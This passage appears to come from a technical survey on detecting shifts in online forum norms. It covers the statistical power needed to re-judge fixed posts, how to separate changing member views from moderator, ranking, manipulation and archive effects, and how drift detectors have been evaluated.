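Because the posts stay the same, new topics can't cause a false alarm, but changes in what words mean still could. If the norm changes just after a round, the change will go undetected for almost six months.

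The number of judgements depends on how small a change the forum wants to detect. If acceptance falls from p₁ to p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number needed in each period is:

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 355 independent judgements in each period. A fall from 70% to 65% would take almost four times as many.

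Asking the same people about the same posts in both rounds makes the test more efficient, because their general strictness cancels out. Suppose 15% of answers change from "accept" to "reject" and 5% change the other way. Acceptance has fallen by the same ten points, but the forum needs only about 155 pairs of answers to detect the change.

Testing several norms at once raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten unchanged norms and a 5% false-alarm limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is about 40%. Lowering the limit to 0.5% for each norm reduces that chance to about 5%, but increases the number of judgements needed per period in the first calculation from 355 to about 600.

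*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes a way to reduce labelling by asking people for labels only after a first test suggests a change. If that test used only text, it would miss a change in norms that left the text unchanged, and nobody would ask the members for labels. Collecting a small random sample of members' judgements each month would avoid this problem.

### Small communities and rare violations

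Even a forum with many posts can have too little evidence about one norm if it relies on its ordinary decisions. If 2% of replies are link-only answers, collecting 355 of them takes 17,750 replies. A forum with 500 replies a month would need almost three years for each period, and the norm could change again in that time.

Judging old posts again avoids the wait, but a small forum may not have enough members to do it. If 40 people each judge nine posts, the forum has 360 answers, but these aren't independent because some people are stricter than others. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the 360 answers contain about as much information as 200 independent ones. If the forum used different members in each period, its chance of detecting the ten-point fall would drop from 80% to about 55%.

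Removals are often even scarcer. For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) collected about 20,000 conversations from 3,200 subreddits, or about six per subreddit, in which a moderator had removed a comment and cited a rule. Moderators also remove many comments without citing a rule, so the true totals are higher, but dividing even those by rule and year could leave very few in each group. If moderators removed one of 20 link-only answers last year and four of 20 this year, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily explain the increase.

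Slow changes also take more data to detect. If acceptance falls steadily from 70% to 60% over two years, the yearly averages are 67.5% and 62.5%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,430 judgements a year. Comparing a short window at each end of the two years would show more of the fall but include fewer judgements. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the change a test finds always depends on how the data is divided. They also point out that a state of affairs may be impossible to detect if it produces few examples while it lasts.

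### Other causes of the same signal

A real change in votes or removals can have causes other than members changing their minds. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Removals | Votes | Fixed posts judged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, stricter moderator | Rise mainly in that moderator's decisions | Little change | No change |
| New ranking algorithm | Little change | Change for many kinds of post at once | No change |
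| Vote manipulation | Little change | Jump on one topic, often from a few accounts | No change in a random sample of members |
| Deleted posts | Differ between earlier and later copies of the archive | Differ between copies | No change |
| Different mix of members | May change later | Change gradually | Overall change, but little among returning members |
| Members change their minds | May change later | Change | Returning members change |

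Several of these checks need data that outsiders don't have. For example, Reddit's public scores don't show who voted, so only the company can look for coordinated accounts. *ValueScope* compares rewritten comments, which reduces the effects of timing and subject, but its predictions still come from votes that a campaign could have distorted.

Deleted posts are a particular problem because they are often the ones that violated the norms. Park and colleagues could not recover 21,000 removed comments, slightly more than they recovered. If an archive kept fewer removed comments from 2015 than from 2020, moderators would seem to have become stricter. Saving each comment and its status on a fixed schedule would prevent such gaps in future, but it can't restore comments already lost.

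Rule edits help establish the order of events. Suppose moderators edit the rule on link-only answers in February, a new moderator joins in March, and removals of these answers double that month. If long-serving moderators are also removing twice as many, the new moderator can't be the whole explanation. The forum can then ask returning members to judge the same link-only answers they judged last year. If members accept these answers as often as before, the moderators are enforcing a rule that members don't yet share. A model should then learn the new rule if its replies must get past the moderators, but not if it is meant to reflect members' taste.

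If the returning members had already become less accepting in a survey before February, the rule probably followed a change in their views. If the rule changed but neither removals nor judgements did, the edit may have changed only the wording, or moderators may not apply the rule. Park and colleagues found that most rules in their data were not enforced, and that enforcement of some types, such as civility rules, varied greatly between communities. They also matched each removal to the rule the moderator had cited. The same matching here would show whether a rise in removals involved the edited rule or a different one.

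Causes can also overlap. A new moderator's decisions may gradually persuade members, and a surge of newcomers may lead to both stricter rules and different votes. Having returning members judge the fixed set of posts again would show whether they had changed their minds, but the forum would have to ask them why.

### Tests on known changes

Cerqueira and colleagues' label swap is a real test of detection because they knew exactly when each change began. It covered sequential alarms and a monitor of features, but not posts or members. Xin and colleagues used real comments, but they leave policy changes and delayed labels to future work. At Xiaohongshu, Lu and colleagues studied a known policy revision on real posts, but their system received the revised labels and did not have to detect the change.

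Research on preference data has concentrated on adapting to changes rather than detecting them, and the changes are usually simulated. In *PREFER* (2026), a study of personalised review summaries, a simulated user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. The system's estimates lagged behind because it received feedback only after each summary. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) introduced data with a different bias every 500 training steps. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on a change that affected three quarters of users over three rounds and then stopped. By the tenth round, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of ordinary updating. These results suggest that a model can follow a change without a separate detector, but they don't show that moderators would learn which norm had changed.

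If a model improves when it is retrained after an alarm, that is weak evidence that the alarm was right. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that detectors with frequent alarms often appear to do well because each alarm leads to retraining on newer data, which can help even if nothing has changed. In their tests on 11 datasets, conventional models without a drift detector often did better than models with one. A forum that only wants accurate predictions might therefore do just as well by retraining on a schedule. An alarm is more useful when moderators want to review a change before retraining the model on it.

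Judging the same posts repeatedly has mainly been used to apply a policy change that a company already knew about, as at Pinterest. Using it to detect changes in members' own views is still a proposal. Pinterest's records could support a stronger test of the other detection methods, because the company has specialists' labels from before and after its policy changes. Researchers could run each method on the moderators' decisions without giving it the dates of the policy changes, then measure how many changes it found, how late it found them, and how often it was wrong.
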